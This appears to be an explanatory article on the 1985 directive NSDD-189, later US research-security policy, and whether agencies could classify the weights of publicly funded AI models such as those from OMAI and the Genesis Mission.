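# NSDD-189 and the classification of publicly funded AI model weights

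## What the 1985 directive says and why it was written

National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) is a United States directive on the control of scientific information. President Ronald Reagan signed it on September 21, 1985. The two-page directive, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), covers fundamental research that the federal government pays for at colleges, universities and laboratories. The results are open by default, and where national security requires secrecy, the funding agency is supposed to classify them.

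The directive came out of an argument about physics and microelectronics, but its rule now also bears on artificial intelligence. Suppose a consortium of universities wins a federal grant to train a large AI model and promises in its proposal to put the finished model online for anyone to download. Eighteen months later the model is nearly done, and tests suggest that it could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. Officials at a security agency want to keep it secret. The researchers answer that the government knew when it funded them that they planned to publish the model. A few lines of the directive determine how far it helps either side, and summaries often omit one of them.

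### Weights, checkpoints and classification

The officials in this example want to keep secret the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights, the model's code and suitable computers can run the model. Developers regularly save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, so the consortium would have usable versions of its model well before the project ended. If a model is open-weight, anyone may download its weights. The developer has no practical way to get those copies back, so an order to keep the weights secret achieves little unless it comes before the release.

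Classification is a formal government decision that information must stay secret, at one of three levels, because its disclosure would damage national security. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, officials use Top Secret where they could reasonably expect disclosure to cause "exceptionally grave damage", Secret for "serious damage", and Confidential for lesser damage.

Only some officials may classify information for the first time, a power known as original classification authority. When Reagan signed the directive, the White House's *Executive Order 12356* (1982) set the rules for who held this power. It gave the authority to agency heads and other officials whom the President had designated, and limited delegation to what administering the order required. About 7,000 people worldwide had the authority, according to a White House figure reported in the National Academies' *Scientific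 Communication and National Security* (1982), the study on which the directive drew. Some agencies that fund research have no such officials. The National Science Foundation, or NSF, told grantees in a 2002 manual that it had no original classification authority and did not normally support classified projects. If such an agency had funded the consortium, someone elsewhere in government would have to make the decision.

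Classification also limits who may work on the results. A person must be officially found trustworthy, usually through a security clearance, and must need the information for authorized government work. Many of the consortium's own students and foreign researchers would probably lose access to the model they had built.

### Soviet collection and the Corson report

In the early 1980s American officials feared that the Soviet Union was catching up in military technology by taking it from the West. An intelligence paper reprinted by the Congressional Research Service (1982) called the Soviet effort "massive, well planned" and described a national program approved at the top of the party and government. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared the KGB's network to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner" and counted the independence of universities among the weaknesses it exploited. According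 to a later National Academies volume, Western governments had some inside evidence for these fears from a KGB officer codenamed Farewell, who in 1981 handed over details of how Moscow chose, organized and paid for its acquisitions.

Universities became involved partly because weapons had begun to depend on recent science, which brought researchers at the frontier of optics or microelectronics closer to military uses than many of them had intended. A growing share of the work was also dual-use, with both civilian and military applications, and private firms paid for much of it.

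The government tried to apply its existing controls to this new area. The best-known case came in 1982, at an international optics symposium in San Diego. Days before the sessions, many researchers learned that their unclassified talks might breach their contracts or the export rules. More than 150 of the 626 scheduled papers were withdrawn. Most came from government employees or from work funded by the Defense Department, and the National Academies panel wondered in a footnote why the funding officers had not reviewed them in time.

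By then, the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation had sponsored a study of the problem. Dale Corson, a nuclear physicist and former president of Cornell University, chaired the panel (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). The panel received secret-level briefings from the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation, and six members saw additional material.

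Intelligence officials told the National Academies panel that Soviet and East European intelligence services had obtained about 70 percent of the militarily significant technology that the Soviet Union had acquired. They attributed only "a small percentage" of such information to contacts with scientists and students. None of the well-documented losses had occurred through open scientific communication. The panel acknowledged that this evidence was thin. The interagency committee that tracked the losses had received its mission only in late 1981, and its data did not yet allow a comparison between channels. To measure the harm properly, analysts would have had to trace many pieces of information from American laboratories into particular Soviet weapons. The panel accepted that people could interpret its failure to find damage in more than one way.

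The panel also argued that secrecy slows down the country that practises it, because researchers cannot learn from each other's results or catch each other's mistakes. It preferred what it called "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead by doing better science, and accepted that adversaries would read some of it. It thought the risk tolerable partly because published basic science rarely has a direct military use. A weapons designer needs know-how, the practical recipe for making something work, which people mostly acquire through long hands-on participation in a laboratory.

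This reasoning applies only partly to AI. A paper about a training method resembles the published science the panel had in mind. A file of weights is closer to a finished product, since someone who downloads it can use the model without having worked with the people who trained it. An official who wanted to classify weights could fairly object that the 1982 findings concerned a different kind of research output. That objection is weaker against the argument that openness is a source of technical strength.

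The National Academies panel wanted no restrictions on most university research. It said agencies should consider classification where government-supported work "demonstrably will lead to military products in a short time". It also left a small gray area between the two for technology that met four conditions: it was developing fast, it had direct military applications or involved dual-use production techniques, it would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term benefit, and no country with weaker controls could supply it. For research in this area, the government could write limited terms into a contract, such as 60 days to request changes to a manuscript, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel added that none of this reduced the government's "ultimate power to classify" research it had supported.

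Three years later the directive repeated the Corson panel's main finding, that universities and open scientific communication had been "a minor contributor" to the transfer of technology. It also warned that "a more significant problem may well develop" as government, universities and industry worked more closely together. The directive left out the gray area, the panel's middle category of research subject to contractual limits. It provides only for unrestricted research and classified research, plus any restrictions Congress has set by statute.

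### The policy, clause by clause

The directive protects only fundamental research, which the White House defined as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It distinguished this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design, production and product utilization, whose results are normally kept secret for commercial or security reasons. The word "ordinarily" ties the definition to the usual practice for that kind of research, so one alarming result does not obviously exclude a project.

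The first of the directive's four policy sentences gives the general aim, that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". The text does not limit "products" to papers, but it does not mention software, data or model weights either. "To the maximum extent possible" makes openness the default but allows exceptions, and the directive gives no test for deciding when openness is no longer possible.

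The second sentence makes an exception when national security requires control over information from federally funded fundamental research, and the mechanism for that control is classification. Under this policy, an agency that is merely uneasy about a result cannot impose a lesser form of secrecy on it. Someone with the proper authority has to decide that the information meets the standard for classification. Lewis Branscomb, then chief scientist of IBM, welcomed this in *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an American Institute of Physics editorial of November 1985. He called classification the only "out" for an agency that felt it had to restrain university research, and a well-understood one. He expected many campuses to respond by declining the project.

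The third sentence gives each agency two duties. The agency must determine, before awarding a grant, contract or cooperative agreement, whether classification is appropriate and, if so, control the results through standard classification procedures. It must also periodically review "all research grants, contracts, or cooperative agreements for potential classification". The directive contains no timetable or criteria for these reviews, and no instructions for handling a project if a reviewer finds a problem.

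The last sentence forbids restrictions on the "conduct or reporting" of federally funded fundamental research that has not received a classification, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". The word "conduct" extends the ban beyond limits on publication to limits on who may take part in a project and how they work. The exception for statutes worried some readers from the start. Branscomb called it a second and more subtle "out", and *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a 1986 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described it as a loophole.

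People who explain the directive often mention only the first half of its third sentence. For example, COGR's *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001), a handout from an association of research universities, summarizes the government's duty as "to review all its research projects prior to award" to see whether they should be classified, and omits periodic review. This was hardly a deception, since COGR attached a copy of the directive and was arguing about export controls on satellites, where later review made little difference. The White House (1985) had set out both duties in full when it announced the policy on September 27. The omission matters for a project like the consortium's because someone who knows only the short version will conclude that an agency can't classify research after making the award, and the directive contains no such rule. The full wording still matters because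 later administrations kept the policy. COGR has quoted a finding by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, that the policy was officially reaffirmed in 2001 and 2010.

### Two readings of the review clause

The scope of the review clause is less clear. One can read it as letting agencies classify work that began as unclassified. An agency can hardly review a grant "periodically" before the grant exists, and a review "for potential classification" would have little purpose if classification could never follow. The ban on other restrictions fits this reading too, because it protects research that "has not received national security classification" but sets no deadline for classifying it.

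Other rules and documents show that officials and scientists expected that open research might produce secrets partway through. Under the 1982 executive order, a grantee who produced information that seemed to need classification had to safeguard it until an authorized official decided, as the National Academies panel noted in its report. The panel favored contract terms for sensitive work partly because they gave researchers notice that the work "may turn out to have national security significance". A 2008 copy of the Department of Energy's regulations in *10 CFR* covered research grants that were not supposed to involve classified information. A recipient who came to believe that a result might be classifiable had to protect it as if it were classified and show it only to the department's Director of Classification until a determination came back. NSF also expected its grants to produce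 classifiable results, though only "in very rare instances".

These rules are weaker support than they may seem. They show that agencies thought work could be classified partway through, but not that an agency may approve a plan to publish and then change its mind when the work has gone as planned.

That gap allows a narrower reading, in which periodic review is a safeguard for unusual cases, such as a project that has drifted from what the agency agreed to fund or a danger that the first determination missed. The wording gives this reading some support. The duty to decide before the award has a stated consequence, control of "the research results", but the duty to review has none. The directive also requires agencies to review their awards and doesn't mention each new result, which sounds more like a check on whether a project is still the one they funded.

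John Marburger, the White House science adviser, took a similar position in January 2003. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, he suggested at a National Academy of Sciences meeting that the government should designate research as classified before it awards the money, and that exceptions should be uncommon.

The narrower reading also better explains what universities thought they had gained. Branscomb expected many campuses to turn down classified projects, and COGR valued the check before the award because it let universities that do no secret research avoid such projects. If the consortium learns of the classification only at month eighteen, it can no longer decline the work, because it has already hired its students and spent much of the grant.

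Both readings let an agency classify weights partway through a project, but they differ over what it needs before it may act. If the review clause grants a real power, a new judgment that the weights are dangerous is enough, provided the ordinary rules of classification allow it. If the clause is a narrow safeguard, officials should be able to point to something that has changed since the award, or that they could not have known then, because they approved a proposal that included the plan to release the weights. This second condition is hard to apply to AI because developers often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it. Officials could describe a dangerous ability as new information, but the researchers could reply that everyone involved knew about this uncertainty at the start, and that the agency accepted it when it funded an open model.

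## How binding the directive is and what later administrations have said

Reagan issued NSDD-189 as an instruction to federal agencies, and Congress never voted on it. The best-known instructions of this kind are executive orders, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that this power is considered an inherent part of the presidency, but that an order's legal effect depends on several considerations.

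A presidential directive carries no less legal weight than an executive order, according to the Department of Justice's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000). Randolph Moss, the acting head of the department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the opinion in January 2000 in response to a question from the White House counsel. He wrote that the effect of a president's decision depends on its substance rather than the document's title, and cited a 1945 opinion that had found that a letter from President Roosevelt had the force of law. Moss also advised that, unless its text says otherwise, a directive stays in force after a change of administration until a president takes further action.

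NSDD-189 has no expiry date, so on this view it has bound agencies since 1985, whether or not anyone reaffirmed it. Moss wrote about directives in general and did not discuss this one. The office's opinions also guide the executive branch, not the courts.

By the same reasoning, a president could revoke the directive or write an exception for AI models without a vote in Congress, while an agency head who wants to keep the consortium's weights secret has to work within it. The researchers might get no warning, because Moss said that a directive can appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but not that it must. If an order's legal effect depends on its substance, one telling agencies to withhold certain unclassified weights would probably override the 1985 policy for those weights, even without mentioning NSDD-189.

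The directive also ranks no higher than Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification. If the consortium argued that the directive barred the government from classifying its weights when the 2009 order allowed it, the government could reply that the later document prevails.

The directive gives agencies duties but provides no appeal, penalty or remedy for a scientist whose agency ignores them. The consortium could quote it to the agency, the White House or a sympathetic member of Congress, and that might well work, but it would be a weak basis for a lawsuit.

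### The 2001 letter and the Pentagon memos

If the directive stays in force without being reaffirmed, a reaffirmation doesn't change its legal status, but it can still show how officials understood the policy and how firmly they meant to follow it.

Condoleezza Rice, national security adviser to President George W. Bush, wrote the first of these statements on November 1, 2001, seven weeks after the September 11 attacks. Her *Letter from National Security Advisor to CSIS* (2001) answered Harold Brown, a former defense secretary. He had told her that a technology council at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, was concerned about the effect of export controls on fundamental research. Rice promised on the President's behalf that the policy in NSDD-189 "shall remain in effect, and we will ensure that this policy is followed".

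That sentence opens with "In the interim" because the administration was about to review its controls on technology transfer. Rice promised to keep the policy during the review. Her letter to a think tank created no new rule and was not an order to agencies, but it publicly committed the White House to openness when much of the pressure was against it.

Rice's argument for openness was partly military. She wrote that the armed forces depended "less and less on internal research and development" and needed innovations from outside. An official worried about AI weights could use the same fact to argue against openness, since other militaries could also take new capabilities from open research.

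Even after Rice's promise, Aftergood (2008), in *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*, reported concern about a growing number of restrictions since 2001 on unclassified research funded by the Department of Defense. John J. Young Jr., the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, responded in June 2008 with a memo to the military services and defense agencies, *Contracted Fundamental Research* (Department of Defense, 2008). He told them not to restrict the results of such research unless it was classified or a statute, regulation or executive order required the restriction.

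Young also restated a definition from two 1987 Pentagon documents, which tied the protection to the department's budget. Basic research counted as fundamental whether a university or a company did it, and applied research counted if a university did it on campus. An applied project on campus could lose that status only in "rare and exceptional circumstances". The work had to be highly likely to reveal the performance of military systems, or manufacturing technologies unique and critical to defense, and the contract or grant had to record the agreed restrictions. This second condition would help the consortium if the Pentagon funded it. Officials who discovered an alarming capability in month eighteen could not use the exception if the grant contained no restrictions, though they could still try to classify the weights.

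Ashton Carter, who held the same post under President Barack Obama, went further in May 2010. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Fundamental Research* (2010) that officials should not structure or manage unclassified awards in ways that brought them under export controls or led to limits on foreign researchers or publication. Exceptions would be "extremely rare" and needed senior managers' approval. Carter also extended the protection to subcontracts. A university working for a company on a restricted defense contract could keep its own part open if it and the company had agreed that the part was fundamental research and the funding office certified it. An AI project that combined a contractor's engineers with a university laboratory might depend on that clause.

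Both memos gave universities less protection than the directive on one point. The 1985 text allows only "applicable U.S. Statutes" to restrict unclassified fundamental research, and Young and Carter added regulations and executive orders. Adding executive orders changes little, since a president can override the directive anyway. Regulations matter more, because an agency can write one without the president, and the directive doesn't let agencies restrict this research by regulation without a basis in statute. An under secretary can't amend a presidential directive, so the narrower exception still governs, but a Pentagon grants officer who followed the memos exactly might not notice that their exception is broader.

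The memos also bear on the directive's vague duty of periodic review. Young told program managers to monitor their awards regularly so that they could act "if the character of the research changes", and Carter repeated the instruction in almost the same words. The instruction favors the narrower reading of the review clause. But neither under secretary said whether research changes character when a model trained as planned turns out to be dangerous, so either side could cite the phrase.

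Both memos bound only the Defense Department. If the National Science Foundation or the Department of Energy funded the consortium, the consortium could cite the memos as evidence of what the directive means, but the funding agency would not have to follow them.

### Controls on people and controls on results

President Donald Trump signed the next major policy, National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), on January 14, 2021, in the last week of his first term. It was meant to protect government-supported research from foreign interference. By then American officials worried mostly about China, particularly its state programs that recruit scientists working abroad. The memorandum kept some of the older language. *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, quotes a passage about "maintaining an open environment"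 for research while protecting intellectual capital and taxpayers' money.

NSPM-33 applied to the agencies that fund research, which passed its requirements on to the people they funded. The Biden administration kept the policy and issued guidance for carrying it out. Agencies were to collect more information from universities and require them to run research security programs. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) lists the main parts of the system that NSPM-33 and later statutes created: disclosure rules, bans on joining certain foreign talent programs, training, university security programs, and risk assessment by agencies.

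These rules work differently from classification. According to the Congressional Research Service, classification and export controls restrict information or research outputs, while research security policy focuses mainly on participants' relationships and behavior. Suppose one of the consortium's lead scientists secretly holds a post at a Chinese military university. Under these rules, the funding agency might refuse the grant or insist that someone else lead the work. The rest of the team could then train the model and publish its weights, and the military university could download them like anyone else. Classifying the weights would prevent the download, but it would also exclude most of the team, including people with no foreign ties.

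It is less clear that controls on participants comply with the directive's ban on restricting the "conduct" of unclassified fundamental research. The government has three good arguments for the controls. First, Congress has written several of them into law, and the directive makes an exception for statutes. Second, an agency that turns down a proposal is choosing what to fund, which is different from restricting research it already funds. This argument is weaker when agencies keep monitoring people after the award, as they increasingly do. Third, NSPM-33 came from a president, so on Moss's reasoning it has the same force as the directive.

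The rule about results has changed much less. In May 2025 the Congressional Research Service judged that the framework of NSDD-189 "has largely persisted" in federal research policy. A later public access policy goes further in one respect. NSDD-189 stops agencies from restricting results but does not oblige anyone to publish them, whereas the later policy directs agencies to require free and immediate release of publications and their supporting data. Whether weights count as supporting data may depend on the project.

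The JASON scientists also reviewed the policy in a 2024 report, *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise*. According to the Congressional Research Service, the report found that since 1985 civilian companies had come to produce more of the innovations that mattered for defense, academic research had moved closer to commercial use, the internet had made research global, and China had become a serious technological competitor. The report still concluded that the directive's principles were valid.

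### The case for revising the policy

House Republicans drew a different conclusion from similar facts in *CCP on the Quad* (2024), a majority staff report from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and the House Committee on Education and the Workforce. The report accepted that NSDD-189 was appropriate for most fields but objected to it for dual-use and emerging technologies, arguing that researchers who work alongside American scientists gain practical know-how that never appears in the published paper, and take it home.

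The staff searched for papers that acknowledged Defense Department funding and had a co-author at a Chinese institution. They found more than 8,800 over about ten years and classed 695 of them as work on AI and autonomy. More than 2,000 of the papers had co-authors from China's defense research and industrial base.

A year later, *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, updated the count with about 1,400 such papers from June 2023 to June 2025. Just over half involved Chinese defense institutions. One was a 2025 paper on a mathematical method for making decisions under uncertainty, which researchers at two American universities wrote with colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Beihang University. The U.S. Navy partly funded the work through a grant on planning missions for swarms of autonomous systems. Beihang has been on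 a Commerce Department list of restricted foreign organizations since 2001 because of its work on rockets and drones.

The House Select Committee also argued that scientific openness depends on reciprocity, and that China does not reciprocate. Beijing had, for example, restricted foreign access to China's largest database of academic papers. The committee criticized Defense Department officials who held that fundamental research should stay open if it was neither controlled nor classified, a position close to the rule that Young and Carter had told them to follow.

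The committee's point about know-how resembles one the Corson panel made in 1982. The panel used it to defend open publication and the House staff used it to argue for limits on who participates, but the two positions are compatible.

Neither position fits a finished AI model very well, because the danger lies much more in the published weights than in know-how. The House reports' proposed reforms would do little about that. In the summary of *CCP on the Quad*, the House staff recommended tighter limits on collaboration, post-award restrictions on work with blacklisted organizations, and better reporting of foreign money. John Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman, introduced the SAFE Research Act along with the 2025 report. It would deny federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with organizations that are controlled by a foreign adversary and pose a security risk. If the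 consortium had no such partners, it could satisfy all of these rules and still release a dangerous model.

Universities and their supporters argue that counting co-authored papers does not show how deep a collaboration was, or even whether it was meaningful. Papers also appear long after the work, so an author's listed employer may not be the one they had when they did the research. The House Select Committee conceded part of this in a footnote, noting that many of the grants it found began before the period it studied and that peer review takes time. Its counts show that contact was common, but they are much weaker evidence of what China gained from it. The Corson panel's evidence had the same limitation four decades earlier.

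The other reply is that restrictions themselves harm security. The Congressional Research Service, citing the Institute for Defense Analyses, reports that more than 20 percent of the American science and engineering workforce was born abroad. Some security rules may discourage such people from coming. This is a strong argument against broad limits on participation. It is a weaker argument against withholding one set of weights, although classifying a university project would probably deter some foreign students too.

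### The measures of 2026

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, adopted several of the House proposals in January 2026. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, signed a memo on security in fundamental research. The department's release, *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, announced a ban on research assistance awards to companies on its list of Chinese military companies, a shared repository of risk reviews, and work on automated vetting and continuous monitoring. Officials would also make yearly spot checks of every award that already had security conditions and at least a quarter of the rest, according to AIP's *DOD increases restrictions on fundamental research with foreign entities*. In *ICYMI* (2026), the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party welcomed the changes and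 credited its own investigation.

In March the Department of War (2026) followed with a new decision matrix, a guide for staff who review proposals for security risks. It still takes its definition of fundamental research from NSDD-189, but it limits the partners a funded researcher may have. By law, the department may not fund a university to do fundamental research with organizations on one list unless an assistant secretary grants a waiver. The department has extended this ban to 13 lists and to the use of equipment from the organizations on them.

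The directive's exception for statutes clearly covers the first ban. The department's extension of the ban rests on its own memos and on NSPM-33, so a university could argue that the directive forbids the extension as a restriction on conduct. The matrix is closer to the universities' position on co-authorship, since joint papers can lead to required safeguards but are not enough by themselves to reject a proposal.

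The Department of War then ordered 30 American institutions to audit their ties with listed foreign organizations and report by August 31, 2026. To stay eligible for federal research funding, they had to carry out strict plans to reduce the risks, including ending problematic partnerships. An agency that disliked the consortium's release plan could apply similar pressure without classifying anything, by hinting at consequences for the universities' next grants. The directive forbids restrictions on reporting unclassified research, but it does not specify whether a threat to future funding counts as one.

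The most recent statement of policy is the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (August 2026), which the White House science office must by law submit to Congress. It credits NSPM-33 with making American research more secure while keeping it open, and it calls for measures much like the Pentagon's, including automated vetting of proposals, monitoring of funded projects where appropriate, and a ban on funding fundamental research at high-risk organizations. The strategy never mentions NSDD-189. The omission does not repeal the directive, but it suggests that the drafters gave it little thought.

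As part of a plan for faster security clearances, the White House also promised to avoid and "roll back over-classification that unnecessarily constrains participation". The passage concerns experts whom secrecy keeps out of national security work and has no bearing on the right to publish, though the consortium could quote it. The strategy also lists foundation models, the large general-purpose AI systems that the consortium is building, among the critical technologies in which agencies are to keep the United States ahead. It has no rule for a publicly funded model that turns out to be dangerous, so an agency facing one would still have to start from the 1985 directive.

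## Before the award: is the project covered, and should it be classified?

Before making the award, an agency considering the consortium's proposal must determine whether the project counts as fundamental research and decide whether to classify the results from the start.

An official with the right authority can classify a project's results whether or not NSDD-189 covers the project, as long as the results meet the ordinary tests for classification. Coverage matters more for milder restrictions, such as requiring the consortium to get permission before publishing or keeping foreign students off the team. If the directive does not cover the project, it does not prevent the agency from imposing these restrictions, and the agency may never need to classify anything.

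### Applying the definition

Coverage depends first on federal funding. The directive applies to "federally-funded" research and sets no minimum federal share, so it probably still covers a project that a company partly pays for. It probably doesn't cover a model that a company trains entirely at its own expense, even if an agency puts its name on it.

The work also has to take place at a college, a university or a laboratory. The consortium easily meets this requirement, but the directive doesn't define "laboratory", and an independent institute or a company's research group might have trouble qualifying. The White House referred in the background paragraph to research at "universities and federal laboratories", which suggests that the drafters meant the government's own laboratories. The policy sentences omit the word "federal", so an institute could fairly argue that they cover other laboratories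 too.

University groups that train AI models often release the weights, while the companies with the most capable models mostly keep theirs secret. Whether the results are of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish therefore depends on whether the project is compared with the universities or the companies. The definition refers to sharing "within the scientific community", which favors the comparison with universities, but a consortium that spends tens of millions of dollars on one large model begins to resemble the companies.

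A promise to withhold results would also count against the project being covered, because results are hard to describe as ordinarily shared if the team has agreed not to share them. The directive has no separate test for such a promise.

That leaves the line between research and industrial development, where a set of weights is most open to dispute.

### Are weights a result or a product?

The researchers' best argument is that the weights are what the experiment produced. If the consortium reports that a new training method makes a model better at chemistry, other scientists need the weights to check the claim properly. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, and the physicist Kathryn Moler made a similar point about AI in science generally, in an op-ed quoted in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025). They wrote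 that scientists should open their data, methods, code and outputs to public scrutiny, and that funders should foster open-source models.

Grant rules also help the researchers. The general grant conditions that NSF (2026) issued in May count software and databases, like reports and journal articles, as "subject writings" produced under an award. The grantee may own the copyright, and the government gets a free license to use and distribute the work for federal purposes. If weights fall into this category, NSF treats them much like a paper, and the license does not let the government stop the owner from publishing them.

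Officials could reply that much of the work on a modern model is engineering. After the main experiments, a team cleans more data, trains the model to follow instructions, corrects its worst behavior and packages it for users. On this view, the paper about the training method is fundamental research and the weights are a product built with that method, much as a paper on laser physics differs from a working laser.

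The researchers have the stronger argument about the consortium's model. The exclusion is for industrial work whose results are ordinarily restricted, and a university group that gives its model away is not doing industrial work in the usual sense. The officials' argument gets stronger as the model becomes a service that an agency has ordered for its own use. One project could also produce both kinds of output, such as checkpoints analyzed in a paper and a polished assistant for laboratory staff, and an agency might reasonably treat them differently.

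### The stricter definition in the export rules

Universities often meet the term "fundamental research" in export law, where it has a slightly different meaning. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main system of export controls on dual-use goods and technology. Section 734.8 of its regulations exempts technology and software that arise during, or result from, fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them. Its definition of fundamental research uses most of NSDD-189's wording but adds the condition that the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons".

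Military export rules have a similar condition. Under the rules as quoted by Oklahoma State University, university research does not count as fundamental research if the university or its researchers accept other restrictions on publication, or if the government funds the work and specific controls on access and dissemination apply.

Research that loses the exemption becomes subject to the export rules, but it does not become secret. The university has to check whether it needs a license before it sends the technology abroad or shares it with some foreign members of its own team. The checking alone is a burden for a laboratory with many international students.

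BIS allows a short delay before publication to protect a patent, and a sponsor's review to check that a paper won't reveal the sponsor's own trade secrets. It also allows scientists at federal agencies and federally funded research centers to go through their employer's release system. However, if the government requires a review and keeps the right to refuse permission, the results do not qualify until the researchers have satisfied every control and are free to publish. Limits on foreign participants have the same effect, but a general reminder that the government may classify the work does not.

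The rule can also penalize caution, because software or technology that researchers decide on their own to restrict can become subject to the export rules. Suppose the consortium finds the dangerous ability on its own and decides to hold the weights back. If weights count as software or technology, it could lose the exemption for them by doing what the officials wanted.

The two definitions can give different answers about the same project, because the directive's depends on how scientists usually treat that kind of work and BIS's depends on what this team has agreed to. If the consortium signs an award that gives the agency a veto over publication, it loses the export exemption, and the agency might then argue that the project is no longer fundamental research under the directive either. That argument is flawed because it would let any agency escape the ban on restrictions by imposing one,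 but a careful university would still avoid signing such an award.

### The open models funded by NSF and NVIDIA

The closest real counterpart to the consortium is Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, leads the project. NSF is contributing $75 million and the chipmaker NVIDIA $77 million for a "fully open" set of models trained on scientific data and literature. Ai2 (2025) announced the award on August 14, 2025.

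NVIDIA is paying slightly more than half, but $75 million of public money should be enough to make the project federally funded. Whether the project's location qualifies is less certain. Ai2 is neither a university nor a federal laboratory, so under the narrow reading of "laboratory" its own work might fall outside the directive. The contributions also support teams at the Universities of Washington, New Mexico, New Hampshire and Hawaii at Hilo, whose work would be covered. An agency would probably treat the project as a whole, because it would be odd for the directive to protect a model's training code written on a campus but not the weights trained on computers at Ai2.

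The project's whole purpose is openness, so it easily meets the test of ordinary publication. Ai2's *NSF OMAI*, the project's web page, listed several releases by March 2026, including the Olmo 3 language models, a group of coding agents, and Molmo 2, a set of models for images and video released with weights, training data and code. An order to keep those weights secret would come too late, but a similar order could matter for a larger model that Ai2 had not yet released.

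On balance, OMAI looks covered, though an official could argue that its models are products rather than research results. The money comes from NSF's program for mid-scale research infrastructure, which pays for shared facilities too big for an ordinary grant, and such a program arguably buys tools for research. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also said in NSF's announcement that American open models should set the standard for business as well as academic research. But under NSF's *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)*, the agency does not normally support products for commercial marketing, and designing a new kind of language model is itself a research problem, unlike pouring concrete for an observatory. OMAI's lawyers would still want to be able to point to the experiments as well as the finished models.

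### The Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy's program is harder to categorize because it contains many kinds of work. President Trump launched it on November 24, 2025, with Executive Order 14363 (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The order requires the department to build a platform that connects federal supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI models, and to train foundation models for particular sciences. By October 2026, the program's first-year cohort had reached 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

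The order requires the department to run the platform in line with the applicable classification and cybersecurity standards. Outside collaborators who use its data, models or computers must comply with classification and export-control requirements, and the department must vet these collaborators. The order also calls for standard agreements on sharing models and for policies on who owns and licenses the results.

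None of this makes Genesis models secret. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, points out that an executive order cannot create new legal authority or funding. The collaborators have to obey existing classification rules. But the order left open who could use the platform, how the department would vet them, and whether the platform would serve science broadly or mainly national security.

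Those details determine whether a university's work on the platform keeps its export exemption. If the university signs an agreement that bars certain nationalities from the project or requires approval to publish, the work loses the exemption, at least for a time. An ordinary identity check for logging in to a supercomputer probably would not remove it. Two professors at the same university could therefore face different rules for training similar models if one has an NSF grant and the other uses the Genesis platform.

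In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) decided to release a class of Genesis models with open weights. The first is Genesis-Science-1, which the department is developing with the American company Arcee AI. The department described the effort as "grounded in the principles of open science". According to its *About Genesis-Science-1*, the release will include the weights, a technical report, and public versions of some of the working environments and demonstrations.

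Genesis-Science-1 may still fall outside the directive. The department calls it a partnership, and its announcement mentions no grant to Arcee. If the company pays for the training itself, the government may contribute mostly data, advice and testing by laboratory scientists. It is also doubtful that a company's training cluster counts as a "laboratory". The department wants a model that its staff can run for years on their own machines, which sounds like product development. A university that contributed a new dataset or evaluation under a federal award would have a much better claim to protection for that work.

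The published procedure does not include a classification review of the finished weights. The Department of Energy (2026) puts offers of data and other material through five stages: scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness of experts and evaluations, technical integration, and final selection. Rights and handling is the natural stage for catching secret or proprietary data, but it applies only to what goes into the model. Arcee AI adds that contributors keep ownership and set the terms of use, so some may bring their own restrictions.

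The department also promises that people will approve decisions about safety, security and publication. In context, this promise is about how scientists will supervise the model when it runs experiments. It doesn't cover who would approve the release of the weights, or what would happen if a late test went badly. The department may have an internal process for that, and it is better placed than NSF to create one because it has its own classification office.

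### Models from a weapons laboratory

The directive covers laboratories, with no exception for Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia, the three that design and maintain nuclear weapons. Scientists there also publish unclassified work on materials, climate and computing. A model that predicts the properties of battery materials could be fundamental research at Livermore, as it would be at a university.

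A model trained on weapons simulations would fail at almost every step, because nobody ordinarily publishes such results and the work supports weapons design and maintenance. It would also avoid the problem of midstream classification, because the simulations would be classified before training began, often as Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. Officials would probably treat the weights as classified from the start too, since a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data.

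The difficult cases lie between these two, and Genesis may create more of them. Its list of challenges grew out of proposals from across the Department of Energy. Slides from the Genesis Mission (2026) show that nine of the 33 topics that passed the first review came from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons program. The department's fact sheet *Genesis Mission Models Team* (April 2026) describes one team, drawn from all 17 national laboratories, that builds models for both the science and the weapons sides of the department and keeps them in a secure shared catalog.

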